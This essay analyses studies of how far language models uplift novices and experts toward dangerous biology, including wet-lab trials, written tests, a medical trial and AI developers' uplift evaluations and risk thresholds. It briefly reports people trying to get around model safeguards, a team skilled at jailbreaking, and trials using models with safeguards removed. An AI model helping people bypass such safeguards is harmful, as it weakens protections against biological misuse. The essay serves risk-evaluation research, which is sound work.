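The essay on METR's website raised the question of how anyone could find a model's wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an attempt to do this by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risk. They focused on one decision in the cloning task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. The choice required only reasoning about sequences, so a model with enough information should have been able to make it.

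Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues originally coded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to produce the right molecules, so it looked as if the other 44 had started with the right materials and failed for lack of practical skill.

Many people, however, had requested several pieces of DNA that included the right ones, so a correct request did not mean a correct choice. Rodriguez and colleagues went through the notebooks and recorded which pieces each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces but a method that would not join them. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked.

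The change makes practical skill look like a smaller obstacle. Overall success among the 60 is the share with a workable plan multiplied by the success rate among those people:

original coding: 56/60 × 12/56 = 93% × 21% = 20%

new coding: 29/60 × 12/29 = 48% × 41% = 20%.

The same 12 people succeed in both cases, but under the new coding more than half of the 60 failed before their manual skill could affect the result.

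Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit because the 29 people who arrived at a good plan may also have been more careful or more capable at the bench. The other 31 might have failed more often even with the right plan.

Looking only at the last attempt could also distort the figure. Suppose someone chose the right pieces in the fourth week, spoiled the sample and then switched to a wrong combination because they blamed the plan. The new coding would record a planning failure, although the original failure was practical. The figure could also err in the other direction, since someone who found the right combination in the last few days would count among the 29 even if they only ran out of time.

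In a rough calculation, if better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and the 31 who lacked one had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the rest, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole model group. The internet group's success rate was 18%, so the model group's slight disadvantage would have become an uplift of about 14 percentage points. If the 31 had succeeded at only half that rate, about 18 people, or 24% of the group, would have completed the task. Under the original coding, correcting the four wrong choices would have added about one success.

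This does not show that the models gave worse guidance than the internet, because the recoded figures cover only the model group and the calculation leaves the internet group's 18% unchanged. Some people in the internet group probably chose wrong combinations too. If they did so as often as the model group, the models' errors would explain why access to a model failed to help with cloning, but not why those with models did slightly worse. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but they used the coding that proved too generous for the model group.

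### Poor prompts or poor models?

A participant could end up with the wrong pieces of DNA for several reasons. They might have asked which pieces to use without giving the model the sequences it needed to compare (a content effect). They might have supplied everything but worded the request in a way that led the model to give a simplified, incomplete answer (a voice effect). The model might have been unable to solve the problem for anyone (model error). Or the model might have given the right answer, and the participant misread or ignored it (a use effect).

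There is good evidence that the models simply made mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with cloning, where the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. The models seem to have given many people enough confidence to proceed without giving them a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models often gave incorrect advice, but that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

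The quality of the questions also made a difference. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models coped much less well with low-quality prompts than the 2026 models do. An expert who understood the task might therefore have received better advice from the same 2025 models than many participants did, and to that extent the trial understates the help available to a more skilled user. The models' improvement since then is one reason Rodriguez and colleagues expect future trials to find more uplift, and it has already weakened any accidental protection that badly written questions gave the public in 2025.

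Whether a malicious novice could easily have avoided the problem depends on what made the prompt poor. Spelling and tone are easy to correct, and a missing sequence is easy to add once the novice knows the model needs it. A vague description of the goal is harder to fix, because the novice may have only a vague idea of the goal. Missing information may not be the only thing that matters, since when Zhou and colleagues varied the fluency of ordinary writing requests, the quality of the answers was linked to both content and spelling.

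A transcript contains only one version of each conversation. It can show that a participant never supplied the sequences, but not whether the model would have answered correctly with them, or whether it would have replied differently to the same facts in an expert's words. To find out, researchers would have to send altered versions of the same messages to the same models. The existing transcripts show that bad advice was common and that poor prompts made it worse, but they leave open how much of the problem came from the way participants sounded. Half of the participants were studying biological subjects, so many may not have sounded much like beginners.

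Mistakes can also compound. If a participant follows a wrong recommendation about which DNA to use, the sample will fail, and they will ask the model how to fix it. If they don't mention their choice of DNA, the model may suggest changes to the handling, and they could spend days improving their technique for a plan that can't work. Their notebook would show a series of practical failures, even though the cause was a wrong answer followed by an incomplete question.

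### How much depends on practical skill?

Before the reanalysis, some commentators thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge limits what AI can do for a novice. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down or teach in words, such as the feel of a delicate movement or a sense that a sample looks wrong. If laboratory work depends heavily on it, a novice would fail even if a model answered every question perfectly. Others thought the mid-2025 models were not good enough.

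The trial offers some support for the first view. Most people in both groups failed at virus production, and both groups preferred YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work. In a separate study, novices who worked on biology problems at a computer gained substantially from models. Of the 29 trial participants with a workable cloning plan, 17 failed. A correct plan was clearly not enough, though poor manual skill may not explain every failure.

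The tacit-knowledge explanation fits cell culture less well. Cell culture requires sterile handling and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher or a model. The model group did even better, so written help may be more useful for manual work than this explanation implies.

A week before the reanalysis appeared, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) had made a broader case against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* argues that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably or to recognize common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt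 a procedure to local conditions can take months or years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only foundational skills.

Jia and colleagues argue that the basics are within reach, citing the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter iGEM (an annual synthetic biology competition), and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most students have teachers, classmates and working instructions, and the totals leave out those who gave up. The trial's participants worked alone and started with only a goal, which is closer to the position of an isolated attacker.

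The trial's results fit this range of difficulty fairly well. About 80% of participants learned to measure liquids accurately, and more than half kept cells alive, but far fewer succeeded at tasks that required planning and carrying out a longer procedure. Participants had 156 hours over eight weeks, which is near the lower end of the time Jia and colleagues would allow for learning to run such a procedure. The trial didn't measure how many would have succeeded after six months.

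Neither publication is a neutral test of the question. Both come from SecureBio and share an author, and Jia and colleagues base their learning times largely on their own laboratory experience. But the recoding of the notebooks is separate evidence, and it weakens the argument from tacit knowledge in one respect, because for 31 of the 48 people who requested cloning materials and failed, the final attempt could not have worked however skilled they were at lab work. The other 17 had a workable plan and still failed. Better prompts alone might not have changed the outcome for them, though a good description or photograph of what went wrong might have.

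## Why people with a model often do worse than the model alone

The models in the wet-lab trial could outscore experts on written tests, yet the novices who used them gained little in the lab. Part of that shortfall appears even on written tests, where a model alone often scores higher than a person using it.

The gap between a model and its users is the model's score on its own minus the users' score. Suppose a model alone gets 50% of the questions right, people using it get 30%, and people with only the internet get 5%. The uplift is 25 percentage points and the gap is 20. A study can therefore find a large uplift even when participants using the model score well below the model alone.

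Researchers who test a model alone give it the full question in the test writer's words. A person using the model might leave out a detail (a content effect), sound like a beginner and get an incomplete reply (a voice effect), or receive the right answer and reject it (a use effect). All three can contribute to the gap between the person's score and the model's, and researchers can't tell from the size of the gap alone which of them happened. People with a model can also do better than the model alone, because they sometimes catch its mistakes.

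The size of the gap also depends on how researchers test the model. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people consult a chatbot about 396 questions from MMLU, a broad academic test. When the model alone had to reply with a single letter, its score on a subject differed from its users' score by 21 points on average. When it could reply freely, the difference fell to 10 points.

### Written biology tests with and without models

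*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured both uplift and the gap. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies data for training them. "In silico" means that the participants did everything on a computer. They counted as novices if they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

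Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer coding and design tasks. Each usually did one task, either with or without models.

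The study had eight sets of tasks, with time limits ranging from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4.

According to the paper's summary, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. That figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with models were about three and a half times as likely to answer correctly.

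People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of them. A dash marks a score that does not appear as a number in the paper.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
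| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |

The first three tests cover practical laboratory problems. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. With four statements there are 16 possible answers, and with ten there are 1,024, so guessing rarely works and low scores are normal. LAB-Bench tests research skills in biology, and Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

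Novices with models outscored experts on the first two tests, but the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30. Some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

The gap is clearest in molecular biology, at 24 points, and in LAB-Bench, at 18. The model scores for these two tests appear to come from the best single model, but participants used many models and sent only a third of their messages to the most popular one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who asked a weaker model would fall behind the best one even if they used its answer perfectly, so poor questions and poor judgment probably account for less than the full 24 and 18 points.

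On the pathogen test, people with models matched the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam they beat the best one, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin because the researchers used only 18 questions, with one participant on each, so a score of 27.8% would equal five correct answers. A few participants also found questions from this test posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

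Models did not help people with the longest task, a six-part virology design problem. People without models averaged 58.2% and people with them averaged 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the published paper that the task was based on, so much of the searching a model could have done was already complete. The task is also a poor guide to the gap between people with a model and the model alone. Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of it and scored zero for each refusal, and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a section that the models' instructions included.

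All the novice scores in the table come from the same ten people. Most were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist. They knew when they had a model, which may have changed how hard they tried. Some had experience in testing models or writing prompts, which the average novice lacks. In one of the paper's sample notes, on a LAB-Bench question, the participant mentions past laboratory work.

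### Questions that experts had already written

The wet-lab trial, which used several of the same models, found no significant uplift. A likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues gave participants written questions, in which experts had already chosen the relevant facts, used the correct terms and, on most of the tests, listed the possible answers. The novices in the laboratory had only a goal and had to work out what the problem was themselves.

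Nothing in the study's rules stopped participants from passing the question on. They had it as a PDF, and the researchers' coding scheme includes pasting it into a model as an example of asking for a direct answer. They report that 80.5% of participants with models asked for a direct answer at least once. The share who pasted the whole question is unknown, because the category also covers people who asked in their own words. (The percentages for participants' behavior all fit a base of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so the researchers probably counted some people once for each test they took.)

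Participants who pasted in an expert's question sent the model the expert's vocabulary and choice of facts, which removed most of the voice and content effects. For example, the beginner with the dense loaf might copy in a professional baker's note that gives the flour, the water, the age of the yeast and an hour's rise at 16°C. He would get the same answer as the baker, even though he still wouldn't know that the temperature matters.

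Small omissions from a prompt still mattered. One participant noticed that a model gave different answers when it was given only the question than when it was also given the answer choices.

The written question also gives people without a model terms to search for, though it probably helps them less than it helps people with one. One participant without a model complained that the sources for a question about pathogens were far too complex to understand, and thought a model could have simplified them.

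If this explanation is right, the study overstates the uplift for a novice who has to define the problem alone. It would more accurately estimate the uplift for someone who can get a well-stated problem from a textbook or a trained acquaintance.

A rival explanation is that answering questions and working at a bench are different tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, takes this view and concludes that AI is removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. Models already do well at recalling facts and designing procedures, but they can't do the physical lab work.

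A lack of physical skill explains why so many people in the laboratory failed even with a sound plan, but it doesn't explain where models helped. If physical skill were the main obstacle, models should have helped most with planning. Instead, the largest gain was in the hands-on work of cell culture, and there was no gain in cloning, where many people's plans could not have worked. The models' own errors account for some of those bad plans, so poor questions can't explain all of them.

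Mistakes also do more damage in lab work than on a test, where a wrong answer affects only one question. Neither study varied how well the problem was stated while keeping the task the same, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### A medical trial that splits the gap in two

A much larger trial outside biology shows how much performance people lose before the model answers and how much they lose afterward. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants were each asked to imagine having a medical problem described in a short text. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

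The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering) or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. The texts included irrelevant details, so people had to decide which facts to pass on.

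The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full text | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 points were lost between the full text and the conversation, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. Content effects, any voice effects and the models' own inconsistency all fall in the first loss. The second is a use effect, because the correct condition had already appeared on the screen.

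The comparison slightly favors the models, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant. A model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. But people were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

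The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming conditions correctly compared with people using the models, so the measured uplift on that task was negative.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see how they went wrong. In 16, the first message lacked facts that the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. In one pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the person sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. That detail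 may explain the different advice, though the researchers present the pair as an example of inconsistency.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A misuse study that used simulated novices to save money could badly underestimate how much worse real novices do than the model alone.

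The trial's models date from 2024, but newer ones can still give advice before getting important details from the patient. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as a brief complaint about vomiting and possible food poisoning. In nine of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included advice on home care, before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the models began by asking about chronic illness or regular medication, although the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection.

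When given a standing instruction to ask questions first, the models stopped giving early advice in all 12 combinations of model and case. Even then, only one of the three models asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. Four invented cases can't show how often models fail, but they suggest that a 2026 model can still fail to ask for information that a novice leaves out.

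Everyday wording may reduce a model's accuracy less than missing facts do. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five recent models judged how urgently patients needed care and were right 70.1% of the time when the question read like a patient's message and 63.6% when it read like an exam. The researchers changed the standing instructions along with the wording, so the improvement may not come from the wording.

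The medical trial fits the idea that expert-written questions help novices. Its participants had to choose what to tell the model and got no uplift, while participants in the biology tests could pass on a complete question and got large uplift. Other differences could also explain the contrast. The biology study used stronger models and gave participants hours instead of minutes. Its control group also had a harder search, since a clear web page about gallstones is easier to find than one about a failed virology experiment.

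### When checking the model makes the answer worse

In the biology tests, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes relied on the models too little. They report that 83.1% of participants with models tried to verify an answer at least once, and 51.9% were unsure which of several models to believe.

Checking an answer only helps if the person can tell a good one from a bad one. Let *m* be the share of questions that the model gets right, *a* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that the person fixes. Then

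person's score = *m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*b*.

On the molecular biology test, the model alone scored 0.492 (*m*) and people with the model scored 0.253. If the model gave them the same answers it gave alone and they fixed none of the wrong ones, they would have had to spoil 49% of the correct ones to score that low. It takes few wrong changes to spoil that many, because an answer counts as correct only if its verdict on every statement is correct. Someone who wrongly changes the model's verdict on one statement in ten will spoil about 47% of its correct answers to questions with six statements.

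The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they reported 100% confidence, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without, so the models improved their judgment somewhat but didn't make it reliable.

The link between deference and success may not be entirely causal. People probably accept answers to simple questions more readily, and models get more of those questions right. The paper doesn't report how strong the link is, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from people trusting the model too little.

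Still, the finding changes what a use effect implies about misuse. When a question has a fixed answer and the model knows more than the user, a novice can avoid much of the use effect by copying the model's answer. This takes no practice, although acting well on the answer often does. A malicious person who trusted the model could therefore get more help than a careful trial participant, without knowing any more biology.

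Deferring to the model works less well when the model is wrong, as when participants in the wet-lab trial followed bad advice about DNA. Expertise does not remove the problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with a model's help, without knowing that the researchers had included some wrong answers. The model raised their accuracy overall but also led them to accept errors. Experts can also rely on a model too little. Bean and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

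How much people can add depends on how good the model is. Chang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o scored well below GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did not fall well below Llama alone, partly because it made more mistakes that they could catch. The two models' scores alone were 25 points apart on average, but the scores of people who used them without first trying the questions themselves were only nine points apart.

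A person improves on the model only if (1 − *m*)*b* is greater than *ma*, where *m* is the share of questions the model gets right, *b* is the share of its wrong answers that the person fixes, and *a* is the share of its right answers that the person spoils. When the model is right half the time, *b* has to be greater than *a*. When it is right 90% of the time, *b* has to be more than nine times *a*. Few novices could manage that, so the better a model becomes at a task, the more a novice gains by copying its answer unchanged.

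## Why novice and expert uplift figures are hard to compare

A novice loses part of a model's help by asking poor questions and misusing good answers. An expert loses less of that help but also needs less, so she may not gain more from the same model. A professional baker whose bread came out dense would get a better answer than a beginner would, but it would make less difference to her because she would probably have worked out for herself that the kitchen was too cold.

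The quality of the questions is rarely the main difference between the novices and experts in a study. A finding that experts gain more than novices therefore usually doesn't show that poor questions keep novices from getting much of what the model can do.

### What separates an expert from a novice

Experts usually write more precisely about their own field. They supply the facts a model needs, which improves its answers, and they use terms that signal training, which may improve the answers further. Better answers raise experts' measured uplift. Experts also tend to start from better ideas, so they are hurt less when a model builds on a user's idea without questioning it. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, graders noticed that the model sometimes did this with participants' unworkable ideas.

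A person with no training in biology can still be good at prompting a model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that about half of the students in its trial used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. The group with more prompting skill, which may be the novices, gets more uplift as a result.

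Experts are usually better at spotting a model's errors, so they can reject a wrong answer and rely on what they know. The ability to spot errors also affects how helpful a model seems. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may be worse at noticing mistakes outside their own field.

An expert's higher starting level, by contrast, tends to lower measured uplift. Someone who would have succeeded without the model adds nothing to measured uplift, however good the model's answer was. A high starting level also leaves less room to improve. A group that succeeds 50% of the time without a model can gain at most 50 percentage points, which would double its success rate, while a group that starts at 5% could gain up to 95 points, a twentyfold increase.

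If a task requires hands-on skill that novices lack, even perfect answers may help them little. A single task can therefore be too easy to measure how much AI helps experts and too hard to measure how much it helps novices.

### The same results on different scales

In another invented trial, 5% of novices and 50% of experts succeed without a model. With a model, novices get a right answer 50% of the time and use it successfully in 40% of those cases, so 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% succeed. Experts get a right answer 80% of the time and use it successfully in 90% of those cases, so 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% succeed. The last column shows what would happen if novices asked questions as well as experts do but still used the answers as novices do.

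| | Novices | Experts | Novices with expert-quality questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a model | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Model's answer is right | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Right answer used successfully | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Success with a model | 20% | 72% | 32% |
| Gain in percentage points | 15 | 22 | 27 |
| Ratio of success rates | 4 | 1.44 | 6.4 |
| Odds ratio | 4.75 | 2.57 | 8.9 |
| Share of failures prevented | 16% | 44% | 28% |

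In the first two columns, experts gain more in points and novices gain more as a ratio. It would be accurate to say either that AI quadruples a novice's chance of success and raises an expert's by less than half, or that experts gain about 50% more points than novices.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone estimating how many more people could carry out a dangerous task needs percentage points, because multiplying the gain in points by the number of people gives the number of extra successes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes its main scenario as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates who could make certain pathogens.

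In the last column, the novices ask better questions but use the answers no better than before. Their gain rises from 15 points to 27, more than the experts' 22. Someone who saw only the 15 and the 22 could not tell whether experts gained more because of their skill at the task or because they asked better questions.

Answer degradation lowers these novices' success rate by 12 percentage points, from 32% to 20%. Poor use of the answers lowers it by 25 points, because 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% would succeed if they asked their own questions but used the answers as well as experts do.

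The reversal depends on one assumption, that everyone who gets a wrong answer fails. Experts might recognize some wrong answers and do the task their own way. Suppose they catch a share *s* of the wrong answers and then succeed at their usual rate of 50%. Their success rate with a model becomes

72% + 20% × *s* × 50%,

which is a gain of 22 + 10*s* points. If experts catch half of the wrong answers, they gain 27 points, the same as novices with expert-quality questions. If they catch more than half, they stay ahead.

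### Experts and students with different models

OpenAI's 2024 trial comes close to a direct comparison because it gave novices and experts the same tasks. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Participants wrote answers to questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

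Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised their completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes at once. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to this correction because the results would have counted as significant without it.

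The experts' gain in accuracy was about three and a half times the students', but the two groups used different models. Students used a standard version of GPT-4 from 2023, which refused some requests. Experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. An automatic text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. When GPT-4 classified the replies instead, the difference was smaller, with 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. OpenAI observed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards.

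The two versions differed in other ways. In one example, the research version listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10. Longer lists could have raised the experts' completeness scores, which rewarded detail, even if the experts had asked the same questions as the students.

OpenAI gave only the experts the research version so that they would not have to overcome refusals, since they were less used to language models than the novices. This compensated for the experts' inexperience with the models, but it also meant that the two groups used different versions.

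The scoring also favored people who already knew the basics, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task. Suppose the model helps everyone with the second and third steps of a three-step part. An expert who already knows the first step gains credit for two more steps, while a student who misses the first step gains none.

Some results fit a content effect. In a small sample of conversations, the experts asked more detailed questions, as expected of people who know which details matter. But the trial can't show how much this contributed to their larger gain. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, partly because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

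Even with identical models, the trial would have been too small to compare the two gains. Each gain is the difference between two group averages, so comparing the gains involves four averages. If the groups are the same size and their scores are equally spread out, the margin of error for the comparison is about 1.4 times (√2) as wide as for either gain alone. The accuracy gains differed by 0.63 points, which is smaller than the experts' gain and less certain.

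### High scores without a control group

A skilled group that does well with a model might have done just as well without it. In a RAND exercise described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers spent up to seven weeks planning imaginary attacks, and judges rated the plans from 1 to 9. Among the 12 main teams, those with a 2023 language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

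The researchers added three teams with different skills, all working on the same scenario with a model. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team that knew language models very well, but not biology, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. The main teams on that scenario scored 3.57 without a model, and 2.37 and 3.24 with one. Walsh concluded that the makeup of a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot.

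That may be true of the scores, but they are weak evidence about uplift, because none of the three added teams had a counterpart without a model. The weakest teams may have started very low and gained a lot, while the strongest may have gained nothing. Judging by the chat logs, the strongest team seems to have gained little from its model. According to Mouton and colleagues, its strength in biology came mainly from careful reading of published research, and its skill at getting past safeguards made no difference to the result. The team also had an advantage in scoring, because only four judges rated its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

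Studies often lack a group needed to compare novice and expert uplift. In the computer-based biology study, Zhang and colleagues tested experts only without a model, so they could compare assisted novices with unassisted experts but could not measure how much a model would help experts.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview have the opposite gap. Ten biologists with doctoral training, but no background in biological weapons or defense, used the model to develop plans for a catastrophe, and every plan had serious flaws. Specialists with more relevant experience regularly produced largely feasible plans with it. This contrast fits Anthropic's description of the model as a multiplier of existing capabilities, but neither group had a control group. Anthropic says experts can already find credible routes to such harm, so their success with the model is not evidence that they needed it.

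Anthropic therefore asked the specialists to rate the uplift. The median rating was 2 out of 4, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. Such a rating depends on the expert's guess about how the work would have gone without the model, which a control group would have measured.

### One model, two different tasks

Anthropic has published the most results that appear to come from matching novice and expert trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed a human trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

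In the novice trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic calls the participants novices, and the trial concerns the threat from people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Groups given a model used versions without safeguards. In the expert trials, people with doctoral-level training wrote a detailed laboratory procedure for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the novices' plans and designed the expert trial and its scoring.

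The table combines scores from the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 cards. The experts' control score is their score with the model divided by the ratio Anthropic reports.

| Model | Participants and task | Control score | Score with model | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Novices, acquisition plan | 25% | 42% | 17 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Novices, acquisition plan | 25% | 63% | 38 | 2.53 |
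| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Experts, virus procedure | about 31% | 40% | 10 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Experts, virus procedure | about 27% | 50% | 22 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Experts, virus procedure | about 34% | 67% | 33 | 1.97 |

Opus 4 appears in both sets of trials, and novices gained more from it than experts did, both in points and as a ratio. This doesn't show that the model helps untrained people more, because the experts must have had a much harder test. The control groups scored almost the same, 25% for the novices and about 27% for the experts, even though trained virologists surely know more about viruses. On the experts' test, the novices might have scored close to zero with or without a model.

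Comparisons between trials of the same task are more reliable, but the conditions of those trials also differed. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, which Anthropic says may explain why the later control group did better. A stronger control group lowers the ratio. The ratio rose only slightly between the two trials, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the gain in points rose by about half, from 22 to 33.

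This affected how the result compared with Anthropic's own threshold. The company had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 in the expert trial would be an important warning sign, and Opus 4.5's ratio was just under 2. Measured against the lower control score from the Opus 4 trial, it would have been about 2.4. That comparison is unfair because the people using Opus 4.5 also had the extra time, but it shows how much a ratio threshold depends on the control group.

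In the novice trial, one threshold was impossible to reach. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score with the model would have given a ratio of only 4. If raw uplift means the difference between the scores, the second threshold was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Anthropic also used a lower limit, treating ratios up to 2.8 as acceptable, and considered Opus 4's 2.53 close enough to that limit to justify releasing the model with stronger protections.

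For Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced the ratio with a fixed standard. Twelve biologists with doctoral training used the model to write a virus procedure, and six worked with only the internet. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but they averaged 4.3. A fixed standard does not depend on the control group's score, but it measures the quality of the procedures, so a skilled enough group could meet it without a model.

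The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better procedures than the control group, but the size of the uplift is less clear because Anthropic shows the average scores in a chart that has been read differently. One reading gives 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's tests, gives 0.27 for the control group, which would make the ratio about 2.4. The readings may differ because the comparison includes an older control group from the Opus 4.5 trial.

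Each group also had only ten people. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but the difference could easily come from who took part. Both groups had 16 hours to work, although the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three.

Later judgments about expert uplift also rest on small samples. Anthropic judged in its card for Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of the chemical and biological tests for a later version, agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about that version but noted that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed chemical weapons.

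### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison needs at least four groups: novices with and without a model, and experts with and without one. Researchers would randomly choose who gets the model within each level of expertise. Everyone would need the same task, time limit, scoring, training in using models, and rules about other sources of help. Everyone with a model would need the same version, safeguards, and tools.

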